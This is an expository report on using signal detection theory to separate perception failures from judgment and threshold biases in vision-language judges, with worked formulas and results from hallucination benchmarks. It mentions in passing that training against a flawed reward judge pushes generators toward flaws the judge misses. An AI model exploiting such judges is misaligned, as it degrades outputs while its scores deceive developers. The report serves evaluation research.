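# Separating failures of perception from failures of judgment in multimodal evaluators

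## How does signal detection theory split an evaluator's errors in two?

A multimodal evaluator is an AI model that takes in an image and text and judges another system's work. That work may be a caption, an answer to a question about a photograph, or an image generated from a written prompt. Most evaluators are vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text, and researchers usually call them judges. The flaws of interest here can be found only by comparing the text with the image. For example, a caption that says a man's tie is red reads well even if the tie in the photograph is blue.

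Developers use judges at several points when building other models. Some judges mark benchmarks. In *Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers of three other multimodal models from 0 to 5, and three human annotators scored the same models for comparison. Khanbayov and Kurban point out in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) that judges also filter training data and choose among candidate outputs. Judges can also supply rewards, the scores that a model in training learns to raise. The image generator of *WeLM-Image* (2026) learned from the scores of four separately trained vision-language models. One scored how well the picture matched the prompt, including the number and positions of objects, and the others scored aesthetics, text rendering and how natural the image looked. A missed flaw does more harm in a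 reward than in a benchmark, because training then pushes the generator towards the flaws the judge misses.

Judges do let flaws pass. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways of getting better pictures from an image generator, training it further and picking the best of several attempts. The paper's vision-language judge passed many wrong images that another vision-language model had picked, which hid much of the gap that people could see between the two methods. A second judge, from a different model family, made the same kind of error to a smaller extent.

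*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a question asks for the name of the park in a photograph. One candidate answer gives a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The other gives no name, which is right because none is visible. Human annotators preferred the answer without a name, but the judge, given the same instructions, chose the one with the invented inscription. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the image does not show the name.

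The judge approved a false claim about an image that it could apparently read. Other judges approve false claims because they misread the image, or because they flag a claim only when the evidence against it is overwhelming. A count of missed flaws doesn't distinguish these cases. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, partly separates them.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

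Suppose an evaluator either flags each output as flawed or passes it. Since the output may or may not be flawed, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Evaluator flags | Evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|
| Output is flawed | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Two rates summarize this table. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs that the evaluator flags, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs that it flags, and the rest are correct rejections. Neither rate is very informative alone, because an evaluator that flags everything has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing flawed outputs from sound ones.

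The theory explains the two rates with a simple model, which uses a single number to represent how much evidence of a flaw each output gives the evaluator. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy illustrates this with a walker on a foggy night who wonders whether someone is approaching. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume add up to one strength of evidence, although no single neuron has to carry the total. Similarly, the model can describe a neural network even if nobody finds the number stored anywhere in it, as long as the network's verdicts come out as if there were one.

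This evidence varies from case to case even when the truth stays the same. A caption that gets a dog's colour wrong may produce strong evidence of a flaw when the dog fills the frame, and almost none when the dog is a few dark pixels under a tree. The evidence also varies for correct outputs, since a correct caption for a strange photograph can look like a mistake. Plotted over many cases, the evidence therefore forms two humps, one for correct outputs and one further to the right for flawed outputs, and the humps overlap in any task of interest.

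The evaluator flags an output when the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold, also called the "criterion". The hit rate is then the share of the flawed hump to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound hump to the right of it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it reduces both. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) stress in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that hits can increase while false alarms decrease only if the humps overlap less. Changing only the threshold moves the evaluator along a fixed curve of possible pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). An evaluator that separates flawed from sound outputs better has a higher curve.

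Signal detection theory gets its name from radar. Radar researchers developed it in the early 1950s, according to *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* (Anderson, 2015), and cognitive scientists soon adopted it to study human decisions. Much of the credit for that step goes to the psychologist John Swets, whom the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets* calls the theory's intellectual father. His 1966 book with David Green became the classic text in psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. Psychologists needed the theory because a listener who fails to report a faint tone may have poor hearing or may be cautious, and the failure looks the same either way.

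Two of the examples in Stanislaw and Todorov's paper closely resemble the situation of an AI judge. In the first, factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. The remedies that work for this would fail if the cause were worse eyesight. In the second, the president of the Radiological Society of North America remarked in 1949 that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This puzzled the profession until they found that radiologists were partly applying different thresholds. Radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low threshold and look again at the positive ones with a high threshold.

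### Discrimination and threshold as numbers

Signal detection theory assigns one number to the distance between the humps and another to the position of the threshold. Both are calculated with a function called z, which converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's spread) from the middle. Half of a bell curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Only 5% of it lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.05) is −1.64, and by symmetry z(0.95) is 1.64. The conversion matters because the same change in percentage can reflect very different changes in evidence. Going from 50% to 54% takes a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, while going from 95% to 99% takes almost seven tenths.

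Discrimination, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the middles of the two humps:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The threshold, written c, is the distance from the point halfway between the humps to the place where the evaluator draws its line:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Both formulas follow from the picture if the humps are bell curves of equal width. With the sound hump centered at 0, the flawed hump centered at d' and the threshold at t, the share of sound outputs above t is F, so z(F) = −t. The share of flawed outputs above t is H, so z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d'. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives t − d'/2, the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the humps. In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the humps are 2 standard deviations apart and the threshold is at 0.5, which gives a hit rate of 93.32%, a false-alarm rate of 30.85%,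 a d' of 2 and a c of −0.5.

A d' of 0 means the verdicts do not separate flawed from sound outputs at all. A c of 0 puts the threshold at the midpoint, where the evidence is equally likely to come from a flawed or a sound output.

The sign of c depends on what counts as the signal, and authors differ on this. From here on, the signal is always a flaw, "yes" means that the evaluator flags the output, and a positive c means that the evaluator is reluctant to flag. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, instead treat a correct answer as the signal and acceptance as "yes". Their d' is the same, but their c has the opposite sign, so an average shift they report as −0.39 is +0.39 here, towards accepting more outputs. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which also reverses the sign of c. Landy measures c from the middle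 of the hump without a signal, so his neutral value is d'/2 instead of 0.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Take two imaginary judges, each of which rates the same 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 45 | 5 | 70% | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| Judge B | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

Judge A classifies 45 flawed and 95 sound outputs correctly, and judge B classifies 70 of each correctly, so both are right on 140 out of 200. The judges look equal on accuracy alone, but B looks better on hits alone because it catches 25 more flaws.

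For judge A, z(0.45) is −0.13 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Their difference is 1.52, and the negative of half their sum is 0.89. For judge B, the two z values are 0.52 and −0.52, so their difference is 1.05 and their sum is zero. A discriminates better than B, but misses many flawed outputs because its threshold is high. If A's threshold moved to the midpoint, A would catch about 78 of the flawed outputs and raise about 22 false alarms, and its accuracy would rise to about 78%. B's threshold is already at the midpoint, so with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, moving it either way would lower B's accuracy.

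The comparison comes out the same way at any matched rate of false alarms. If B flagged only 5 of the 100 sound outputs, as A does, it would catch about 28 flaws to A's 45. If A flagged 30 sound outputs, as B does, it would catch about 84 flaws to B's 70. (These projections lean on the equal bell curves, which the verdicts of a real evaluator may fit badly.)

Judge A is realistic. In a test by Cai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged answers to questions about images, with no explanation attached. It rejected 40.6% of the wrong answers and 6.1% of the right ones, which gives a d' of 1.31 and a c of 0.89.

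It would be too quick, though, to call a c of 0.89 a defect. The midpoint is the best place for the threshold only if flaws are as common as sound work and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Landy derives the best position for other cases, and in terms of c it is

best c = (1/d') × ln(sound outputs per flawed output × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where ln is the natural logarithm and each cost is the difference in value between the right verdict and the wrong one. With equal costs, judge A's threshold would be ideal for a stream that held 3.8 sound outputs for every flawed one. With nine sound outputs for every flawed one, the best c for judge A would be about 1.45, and a judge that looked far too lenient on the balanced test would in fact be flagging too freely. The two considerations can also pull against each other, as they do for Landy's airport baggage screeners. Bombs are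 very rare, which argues for a high threshold, but to miss one is a catastrophe, which argues for a low one. A judge that screens training rewards may be in a similar position if serious flaws are uncommon but training amplifies each one that gets through.

### Perception, use and threshold

When an evaluator passes a flawed output, the fault may lie in any of three places. In a failure of perception, the evaluator has no correct reading of the visual fact that would expose the flaw. For example, it takes the blue tie for red or does not register the tie. In a failure of use, the evaluator can report the fact when asked, but its verdict does not follow from that fact, as with the park bench. In a threshold bias, the evaluator's threshold for flagging is too high or too low, given how common flaws are and how much each kind of error matters. Failures of use and threshold biases both arise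 after the evaluator has read the image, and the term "failure of judgment" covers both.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguish perception from use in much the same way and measure failures of each. They gave judges pairs of responses that differed only in that one misdescribed something in the image, while its reasoning stayed plausible. A judge erred if it failed to rank the correct response higher. After an error, they tested whether the judge could answer a direct question about the image, and counted a wrong answer as a failure of perception and a right answer as a failure of use. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, erred on 30.5% of the pairs, with 14.0% classed as failures of perception and 16.4% as failures of use. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a small judge model, the figures were 9.4% and 14.1%. The direct question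 is only a proxy for what the judge perceived during judging, since it may read the image differently in the two tasks. Still, the results suggest that more than half of each model's errors occurred when it could have identified the relevant visual fact.

The measures d' and c do not cleanly separate perception from judgment, so they do not map neatly onto the three failures. Park and colleagues' judges compared two responses side by side, as did the judge in the park case. Such a comparison involves no threshold, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain, because the evaluator only has to choose the response with the stronger evidence. Every error in these comparisons therefore lowers d', including errors by models that could read the image perfectly well. The threshold measure, c, is also ambiguous. If a persuasive text weakens the evidence of a flaw by the same amount in every output, flawed or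 sound, both distributions shift to the left while the threshold stays where it was, and the resulting hit and false-alarm rates are exactly those of an evaluator that has raised its threshold.

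## How are discrimination and threshold measured from an evaluator's verdicts?

To measure d' and c, a tester needs a set of outputs whose flaws are already known and one verdict from the evaluator on each output. The arithmetic is short, and most of the work is choosing the outputs and working out how far to trust the result.

### Building the test set

Flawed and sound outputs should differ as little as possible apart from the flaw. If the flawed captions in a test are also longer, an evaluator can get a high d' without looking at the image. Writing captions in pairs removes much of this problem. For a photograph of a man in a blue tie, one caption mentions a blue tie and the other a red one. An evaluator could still do well by preferring the more common tie colour. Adding a second photograph, in which the tie is red, prevents this because each caption is then right for one photograph and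 wrong for the other.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same design for text-only language models. Each question in its benchmark, FlipAct, describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. One group of four questions pairs each of two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with each of two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. All four questions need the same knowledge, and only the state of the room decides whether a given tool helps. A model that ignores the room gives the same answer about the humidifier, with the same confidence, in both rooms. A model that takes the room into account but says yes too readily may also answer yes both times, but with more confidence for the dry room. To check that the wording did not reveal the answers, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on the words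 of the questions. It did no better than chance on situations and tools it had not seen. A similar check for a multimodal test set is to run the evaluator without the images.

The choice of items can affect d' more than the choice of model. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark Bio-VQA and tested whether 18 vision-language models could tell if two photographs show the same individual animal. In the easy pairs, photographs of the same animal looked alike and photographs of different animals did not. The hard pairs reversed this. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, had a d' of 2.06 on the easy pairs, 0.68 on random ones and −0.74 on the hard ones. A negative d' means that the model answered "same" more often for different animals than for a single animal. Seventeen of the 18 models had a negative d' on the hard pairs, probably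 because they relied on resemblance, which was misleading there. A d' therefore describes an evaluator on a particular test set and should be reported with that test set's name.

### From verdicts to two numbers

The tester first has to turn each reply into a verdict, and careless parsing can create a threshold that the evaluator doesn't have. A program that searches for "not" would take "I am not sure" for a no. On several outside benchmarks, Dong and colleagues counted unreadable replies as decisions not to act, and for one model on one benchmark these made up 12.5% of replies. If an evaluator's unreadable replies count as passes, its c rises even though it never decided to pass those items.

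It is best to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that readers can recompute d' and c. A difficulty arises when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The standard correction replaces x flags out of n outputs with

(x + 0.5) / (n + 1)

so that 100 hits out of 100 become 0.995, and z becomes 2.58. Both Dong and colleagues and Rayeed and colleagues apply this to every rate, including the unproblematic ones, which treats all models alike. The cost is small. For judge A from the previous section, d' falls from 1.52 to 1.48.

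The correction can't make up for a lack of data, though. The z for a perfect hit rate depends on the number of flawed outputs in the test. It is 1.98 with 20, 2.58 with 100 and 3.29 with 1,000. In Bio-VQA, the signal is a matching pair, so a negative c means readiness to answer yes. One model, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, answered yes to every pair. Its d' was 0, as it should be, and its c was −3.09. The correction gives that c to any model that answers yes to all 500 pairs of each kind for a species, and twice as many pairs would have made the same model look more biased.

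### How uncertain the numbers are

Testers usually compute a confidence interval for d' or c with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set at random from the original, with replacement, so some items repeat and others are left out. They compute the statistic on a few thousand such sets and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

For rates well away from 0 and 1, a formula gives nearly the same answer. The standard error of d', with n outputs in each class, is about

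√( H(1 − H) / (n × h(H)²) + F(1 − F) / (n × h(F)²) )

where h(H) is the height of the standard bell curve at z(H), and h(F) its height at z(F). Take an evaluator with a d' of 1 and a neutral threshold, which flags 69% of flawed outputs and 31% of sound ones. With 100 outputs in each class, the standard error is 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.36. The interval for c is half as wide, at ±0.18. Narrowing the interval for d' to ±0.1 would take about 1,300 outputs in each class.

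On 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, judge A from the previous section has a d' of 1.52 ± 0.48, and judge B has a d' of 1.05 ± 0.37. A's interval is wider because its false-alarm rate is based on only five false alarms. If the errors are independent, the difference in d' is 0.47 ± 0.60, which includes zero, while the difference in c is 0.89 ± 0.30. The test would therefore show that A is more reluctant to flag, but not that A discriminates better. Showing better discrimination at the same rates would take about 170 outputs in each class. When both judges rate the same outputs, the tester can also bootstrap the difference, which often gives a narrower interval because some outputs are hard for both judges.

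Treating items that share an image as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Dong and colleagues therefore resampled whole situations, keeping together all questions with the same description. In a test of captions, the photograph is the natural unit to resample. Dong and colleagues also split their questions into random halves and measured how well the two halves agreed on a model's discrimination. The reliability, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.96 when they split by tool and 0.91 when they kept each situation in one half.

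### What graded scores add

A judge's yes-or-no verdicts give one point on the ROC curve. Many judges give scores instead, and then each cut-off gives a point. Suppose a judge rates 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs from 1 to 5 for how likely each is to contain a flaw.

| Flag if the score is | Hits | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 5 | 1.54 |
| 4 or more | 67 | 20 | 1.28 |
| 3 or more | 80 | 40 | 1.09 |
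| 2 or more | 91 | 70 | 0.82 |

These points, joined with the corners where the judge flags nothing and everything, form a curve with an area of 0.79 under it. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for perfect separation. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or require the two distributions to be normal.

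In the last column of the table, d' falls by almost half as the cut-off moves from 5 to 2, even though the scores stay the same. This happens because the scores break the equal-width assumption behind d'. A tester who saw only the verdicts at two of these cut-offs would wrongly conclude that discrimination had changed.

Plotting z(H) against z(F) tests the assumption. If the humps are bell curves of equal width, z(H) always exceeds z(F) by d', so the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. If the widths differ, the line's slope, s, equals the spread of the evidence for sound outputs divided by the spread for flawed ones. Here the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.67, so the spread is 1.5 times as large for flawed outputs. That could easily happen with real flaws, since some are glaring and others almost invisible.

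The measure d_a allows for unequal widths. It is the distance between the middles of the humps, divided by the root mean square of their two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

When s is 1, d_a equals d'. In the example, d_a is about 1.2 at all four cut-offs, so the apparent change in discrimination disappears. For bell curves, d_a also equals √2 × z(area). Rayeed and colleagues used this conversion to compare their models with MegaDescriptor, a specialist system for recognizing individual animals that returns a similarity score instead of a yes or no. On random pairs of zebras, its area was 0.698, which converts to a d_a of 0.73.

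### Unequal spread in language models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how badly three text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters break the equal-width assumption. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, and the untuned Llama 3 base model. Each answered 8,000 factual questions from two datasets at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. (Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words.) The signal was a correct answer, and the evidence was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its own answer.

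The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. For trivia questions at a temperature of 1, it was 0.63 for the tuned Llama, 0.57 for Mistral and 0.78 for the base model, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human recognition memory. Because correct answers were treated as the signal, these slopes mean that evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. Treating errors as the signal would put the slopes above 1, so the result does not predict whether a judge's slope will be above or below 1, but it does suggest that equally variable evidence for right and wrong answers is a poor default assumption.

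The areas and slopes are safer to rely on than the paper's d_a values. Cacioli prints the formula for d_a with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F), which is correct only if s is the inverse of the ratio the paper defines. Some of the d_a values are also very imprecise. At the lowest temperature, the 95% interval for Mistral's d_a ran from 1.51 to 4.55.

The study mainly tested whether temperature moves only the threshold, as changing the rewards for hits and false alarms does in experiments on people. It found that temperature also changes measured discrimination. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the base model's area on trivia questions grew from 0.75 to 0.86 and its c moved from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. The area grew even though the model hadn't learned anything. A higher temperature changes the answers themselves, and here it also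 spread the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers further apart.

An evaluator rates work that already exists, so temperature can't change its items in this way. But temperature can still change any reasoning the evaluator writes before its verdict, so it is a doubtful control for the threshold. Cautious instructions also worked poorly. In the two tuned models, they shifted c by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25.

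### Choosing between two outputs

When a judge compares two outputs, exactly one of them flawed, and has no preference for either position, it picks the output with less evidence of a flaw. The difference in evidence between the two averages d', and its standard deviation is √2 because both outputs contribute noise. The proportion of correct choices then gives

d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

A judge with a d' of 1 is right 76% of the time when it chooses between two outputs, but 69% of the time when it gives a separate verdict on each with a neutral threshold. Raw accuracies from the two formats are therefore not comparable, even when the outputs are the same.

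Comparison removes the threshold for flagging, but a preference for a position can take its place. Suppose a judge has to name the flawed output. It names the first output in 90% of pairs when the first is flawed, and in 50% when the second is. It is right 70% of the time overall, and the formula above gives a d' of 0.74. To allow for the preference, treat "the first is flawed" as the signal, so that H is 0.90 and F is 0.50. Then

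d' = (z(H) − z(F)) / √2

which gives 0.91. The usual formula for c gives −0.64, a strong tendency to blame the first output. This calculation is possible only if the tester records the results for the two orders separately.

Estimates from different formats may still differ after conversion. Cacioli also gave the models 2,000 questions with four options each. The tuned Llama chose correctly 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3.31, compared with a d_a of 1.39 from its log-probabilities. Scores close to perfect make d' imprecise. The wrong options also came from other questions, while the log-probability test used the model's own mistakes, which often had high log-probabilities.

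### Why thresholds don't carry over between benchmarks

The zero point of c is midway between the humps, so it depends on the items. A judge might flag an output whenever the evidence exceeds 1.5, on a scale where sound outputs center on 0. If the benchmark's flaws are blatant and flawed outputs center on 3, the midpoint is 1.5 and c is 0. If the flaws are subtle and flawed outputs center on 1, the midpoint is 0.5 and c is 1. The judge's threshold is the same on both benchmarks, but c makes it seem neutral on the first and very reluctant to flag outputs on the second.

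Bio-VQA may contain a real example of c changing while the threshold stays fixed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's c fell from −0.88 on easy pairs to −1.32 on random pairs and −1.53 on hard pairs, although the question stayed the same. Most of the models tested show this trend, which Rayeed and colleagues interpret as a growing readiness to answer yes when the models should have been cautious. But a fixed threshold on resemblance would produce the same trend if harder pairs raised the midpoint from which c is measured. This explanation is at least as plausible, because the researchers themselves attribute the negative d' values to models applying one unchanging rule about resemblance.

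Comparing thresholds properly requires a scale of evidence with a fixed zero. FlipAct computes one by rule. Each situation has a state v, a whole number whose target is 0, and each tool shifts the state by a whole number m. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer it brings the state to the target:

evidence = |v| − |v + m|

The right answer is yes if the result is above zero. For the four questions about the rooms, the rule gives these values.

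| | Very dry room (v = −2) | Dangerously wet room (v = +3) |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (m = +2) | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 3 − 5 = −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier (m = −3) | 2 − 5 = −3, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

For each model, Dong and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the share of yes answers at each level of evidence. The steepness of the curve measures discrimination, and the threshold, τ, is the level of evidence at which the curve crosses one half. A positive τ means the model is reluctant to recommend action.

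They fitted 44 open models this way. Of the 21 whose thresholds they could determine well with reasoning modes switched off, 18 were reluctant to answer yes. The median model answered yes to 47% of the questions where the tool would help and to 15% of those where it would do harm. A model with exactly those rates would have a d' of 0.96 and a c of 0.56. Size did not determine the threshold, since two releases of Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters each had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10. Language models had estimated the strength of each tool, but errors in those estimates can't explain the reluctance, because simulated errors made the fitted models look more willing to act.

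The scale is less precise than this description suggests. Models responded to whether a tool would help or harm, but hardly at all to how much. For nine of the 21 models, the share of yes answers never reached one half at any level of evidence, so τ comes from the fitted curve rather than observed answers. Only the sign and rank of τ are meaningful, not its exact value. It also has a correlation of 0.999 with c/d'. FlipAct's main advantage is probably that all models answer the same balanced questions, and a rule determines the right answers.

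Even a threshold measured this carefully predicts little about thresholds on other tasks. Across 18 models, discrimination on FlipAct correlated at 0.67 to 0.70 with d' on three of four outside benchmarks about when to act. The threshold's correlation with c was near zero on two of the four benchmarks and weak on a third. On the fourth it was 0.51, but that result depended on three models. Either c means something different on each benchmark, or models use different thresholds for different tasks, and these correlations don't distinguish between the two explanations. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's threshold on the kind of work it will evaluate.

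### A liking for the word "No"

A model may also answer no because it favours that word, whatever the question. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models for this by reversing the question. In place of whether using the tool is a wise choice, they asked, for example, whether it is a mistake, so that "No" now meant "use the tool". A real reluctance to act should survive the change, while a liking for "No" should turn into eagerness to act. If b is the strength of that liking and τ_d is the threshold without it, then

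τ (original wording) = τ_d + b

τ (reversed wording) = τ_d − b

so the average of the two results is the threshold, and half their difference is the liking for "No".

For Qwen3.5-9B, the original wording gave a τ of +3.37, which looks like extreme reluctance, but the split gave a τ_d of only 0.32 and a b of 3.04. Two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B showed the same pattern, answering no to most questions under either wording. The other 12 models stayed reluctant after the correction; Gemma-2-27b, for example, had a τ_d of 2.80 and a b of −0.30. As a check, the researchers ran the test on a model that returns a probability, and so has no bias toward an answer word, and b was close to zero. The reversed questions gave noisier results, and for some models the curve could not be fitted reliably, so the split detects a large bias toward "No" better than it measures a small one.

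The same method works for a judge of captions. One version of the prompt asks whether the caption contains an error, and the other asks whether it is accurate. A bias toward "No" makes the judge lenient under the first wording and severe under the second. Suppose c, calculated with flagging an error as the positive response under both wordings, is 0.9 under the first and −0.3 under the second. The judge's threshold is then the average, 0.3, and its bias toward "No" is half the difference, 0.6. A tester who used only the first wording would have attributed the whole 0.9 to the judge's threshold for flagging errors.

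## What does the split reveal about tests of object hallucination?

Object hallucination occurs when a vision-language model mentions an object that is not in the image. The usual tests consist of yes/no questions, so both discrimination (d') and threshold (c) can be calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates. Papers have mostly reported accuracy instead. By that measure, a family of remedies looked effective, although they had mainly made models more likely to answer yes. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies the same split between discrimination and threshold to hallucination in general.

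### POPE

The best-known test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). It uses 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects in the photograph and three are about absent ones, so the right answer is yes half the time.

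POPE has three versions, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random version draws them by chance. The popular version takes the most common objects in the collection that are missing from the photograph. The adversarial version takes the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a knife when it shows a fork and a plate. Li and colleagues had found that models tend to invent objects of the last two kinds. About half of the objects that models invented in captions were among the ten most common in COCO.

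In POPE, the signal is the presence of an object. Answering yes when the object is present is a hit, a hallucination is a false alarm, and a positive c means a bias toward answering no. The direction reverses when a judge uses the same question to check a caption. If the caption mentions a chair, answering yes passes the caption, so a judge that answers yes too readily misses flaws.

Li and colleagues' results for three early models on the random version show how much information an accuracy score can omit. The last three columns were calculated for this report from the published hit rates and shares of yes answers.

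| | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 54.4% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 1.54 | −2.11 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8% | 82.7% | 27.0% | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.7% | 93.9% | 16.5% | 2.52 | −0.29 |

LLaVA's accuracy is barely above chance, and MiniGPT-4's is 23 points higher. Yet their d' is practically the same, so the gap comes from LLaVA's tendency to answer yes to nearly everything. LLaVA missed only three of 1,500 present objects, which makes its d' uncertain by about 0.4 either way, but the value is still clearly above the zero that guessing would produce.

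POPE's main score, F1, adds to the problem because it treats yes and no answers unequally. It combines the hit rate with the share of yes answers that are right. A model that always answers yes gets 66.7, while one that always answers no gets 0, although neither can tell present objects from absent ones. Answering yes more often can therefore raise F1 even when accuracy stays the same.

The answers do seem to reflect what a model would write on its own. InstructBLIP said no to 1,303 objects, and its captions mentioned none of them. It said yes to all 664 objects that its captions did mention. But Li and colleagues ran this check only on the two models with fairly balanced answers, so it provides little evidence about a model like LLaVA.

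### An early test for yes-bias

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HallusionBench*, measured models' tendency to say yes separately from their accuracy. The benchmark has 1,129 handwritten questions about 346 images. They edited about half of the images, often so that the right answer changed. Their first measure of bias is the share of questions that a model answers with yes, minus the share for which yes is right. Their second is the share of the model's errors in which it said yes when the right answer was no.

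For LLaVA-1.5-13B, a later and larger LLaVA model, the two numbers were 0.26 and 0.75, which indicates a strong bias towards yes. For OpenAI's GPT-4V, they were 0.06 and 0.58. Random answers gave 0.08 and 0.57, so GPT-4V was about as balanced as random guessing.

These two measures show the direction of a bias, but their values also depend on discrimination. Suppose two models both have a c of −0.5 on a balanced test. The measures are 0.19 and 0.73 for the one with a d' of 0.5, and 0.07 and 0.87 for the one with a d' of 3. The model with the higher d' looks less biased on the first measure and more biased on the second, even though both models have the same c.

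### How contrastive decoding works

Contrastive decoding is meant to suppress hallucinations while a model generates text, without retraining. Most later work builds on visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They reasoned that models invent objects when they rely on language patterns instead of the image. For example, a model shown a black banana becomes more likely to call it "yellow" or "green" as noise covers the picture. The output for a noisy image should therefore reflect those language patterns, and subtracting it from the output for the original image should leave what the model draws from the image itself.

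For each word of the answer, VCD goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and record its raw score, called a logit, for every possible next word.
2. Run the model again on a copy of the image covered in random noise.
3. Combine the two sets of scores: new score = (1 + α) × original score − α × noisy score, where α sets the strength of the contrast and is usually 1.
4. Discard every word whose probability with the original image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's. This "adaptive plausibility constraint" prevents the subtraction from promoting nonsense.
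5. Choose the next word from those that remain.

For a yes/no question, all that matters is the margin m, the score for yes minus the score for no. If m′ is the margin with the noisy image, then

new margin = m + α(m − m′)

The contrast therefore pushes the answer towards yes whenever noise makes the model less likely to answer yes. This helps distinguish present objects from absent ones only if noise lowers the margin more for present objects. If noise lowers both margins equally, the contrast only lowers the threshold for answering yes.

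Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE. Their baseline sampled each word at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely word.

### Two other explanations for the gains

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argued in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the improvements had nothing to do with hallucination. One source was a shift towards answering yes. Noise hides objects, so a model given a noisy image tends to answer no, and subtracting its scores favours yes. On most versions of POPE, the models they tested already answered yes too rarely, so the shift raised accuracy.

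The other source was the plausibility constraint. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, and it assigns 91.2% to no, the correct answer, and 8.8% to yes. Greedy decoding always gives the right answer, but sampling gives the wrong one 8.8% of the time. The constraint discards yes because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%. In general, it makes the answer certain once either option has a probability above about 91%, so sampling becomes nearly greedy.

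To test the first explanation, the researchers built two sham remedies that could not improve a model's perception. One added an instruction to answer yes if possible. The other changed the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no were close. For LLaVA-1.5-13B on the random version of POPE, accuracy was 86.7% with greedy decoding, 89.2% with VCD, 90.2% with the added instruction, and 90.0% with close calls changed to yes. Changing close calls to yes beat VCD in all nine comparisons across three models and all three COCO versions.

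The shams also lowered accuracy where VCD did. LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered yes too often on the adversarial version of POPE built from GQA, another collection of photographs with questions. Its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0% with VCD and to 76.4% with the rule for close calls.

### The results as d' and c

Yin and colleagues published accuracies and yes-rates, the share of questions that a model answers with yes. If yes is right for half the questions, these determine the hit and false-alarm rates:

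H = accuracy + yes-rate − ½

F = yes-rate − accuracy + ½

The table applies this to LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The last four columns are this text's own calculation.

| | Accuracy | Yes-rate | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COCO, random** | | | | | | |
| No remedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 | 0.66 |
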